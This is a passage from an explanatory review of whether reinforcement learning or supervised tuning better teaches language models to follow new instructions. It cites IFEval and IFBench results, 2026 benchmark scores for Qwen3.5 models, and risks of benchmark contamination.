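| Supervised, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| The same with varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed commands. But on Chu and colleagues' test, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, they raised the score only from 6% to 7%. Training on reasoning raised it much more, presumably because the new rule also requires arithmetic with larger numbers than the model had practised. So a lack of variety in the prompts explains why a model ignores a new instruction, but adding variety does not give the model the skill to carry it out.

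The experiment shows that supervised tuning need not lead to memorisation, but not that it is as good as RL in general. The worked reasoning came from a model that the researchers had first trained with RL on each task. They also chose the best version of each model partly by its results on these tests, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave supervised tuning too little data, with one correct response to each question, while RL typically tries eight. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Supervised tuning did worse than RL with one response per question, but about as well with about 138,000 responses, as many as RL had used. It did better still when a tenth of the responses came from a different model.

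They attribute the improvement to rare solution methods, which a larger dataset is more likely to contain. However, most of the successful data came from the model they had already trained with RL, so the result depends partly on that training. They also tested reasoning, not instruction following. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which covers models that handle images, agrees that RL generalises better but also tries to improve supervised tuning through the data, by filtering the examples.

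The closest comparison for precise instructions comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who trained Tülu with GRPO and with DPO, using the same prompts and checking programs. DPO, like supervised tuning, learns from fixed responses.

| Starting point | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| After instruction tuning | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| After preference training | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
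| After preference training | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO was about 9 or 10 points ahead on IFEval but only 1 to 3 points ahead on IFBench. In this experiment, reinforcement learning mostly made models better at the kinds of instruction they had practised. If it had mainly taught them to follow new kinds, its advantage should have been at least as large on IFBench. A direct test would compare GRPO with supervised tuning on the same varied constraints, with equal numbers of responses.

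### Scores in 2026

Scores on IFBench have risen substantially. Qwen3-32B scored below 50%, but LLM Stats' *IFBench*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 76.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, a later and slightly smaller model from the same developer. LLM Stats' *IFEval* lists 95.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, the highest score among the 64 models on the page. The gap between the model's two scores is 18.5 points, compared with more than 50 for Tülu 3 in 2025.

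Size does not seem to explain the improvement, since the much larger Qwen3.5-397B also scores 76.5%. Although Qwen3.5-27B rarely fell back on the default answer in Farajidizaji and Raina's experiments, it still fails almost a quarter of IFBench. (LLM Stats puts Hermes 3 70B first, with 81.2%. That is hard to believe for a model from 2024, and may be an IFEval score in the wrong list.)

The results for the two Qwen3.5 models don't establish how large the gap is for the strongest models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, added IFBench to its index of overall ability because developers cared about instruction following, and a staff member told Ai2 that the test was challenging even for frontier models. LabIndex, a reference site, reports that Artificial Analysis uses 294 of the 300 prompts, so small differences between its scores and those from other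 sources may not reflect a difference in ability.

Contamination could also have raised the newer scores. The 58 constraints were new to most models in July 2025, but the list and the checking programs have been public since then. A developer can use them to generate as much practice material as it likes without copying any test prompts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the developers of both models in their study had already done something similar with IFEval. A model trained this way would have learned 58 more kinds of constraint but might be no better at following a new one. Rewording the prompts would not reveal this, because the model would have learned the constraints rather than the prompts. Testing for it would require constraints written after the model's training ended, ideally including a few easy ones.
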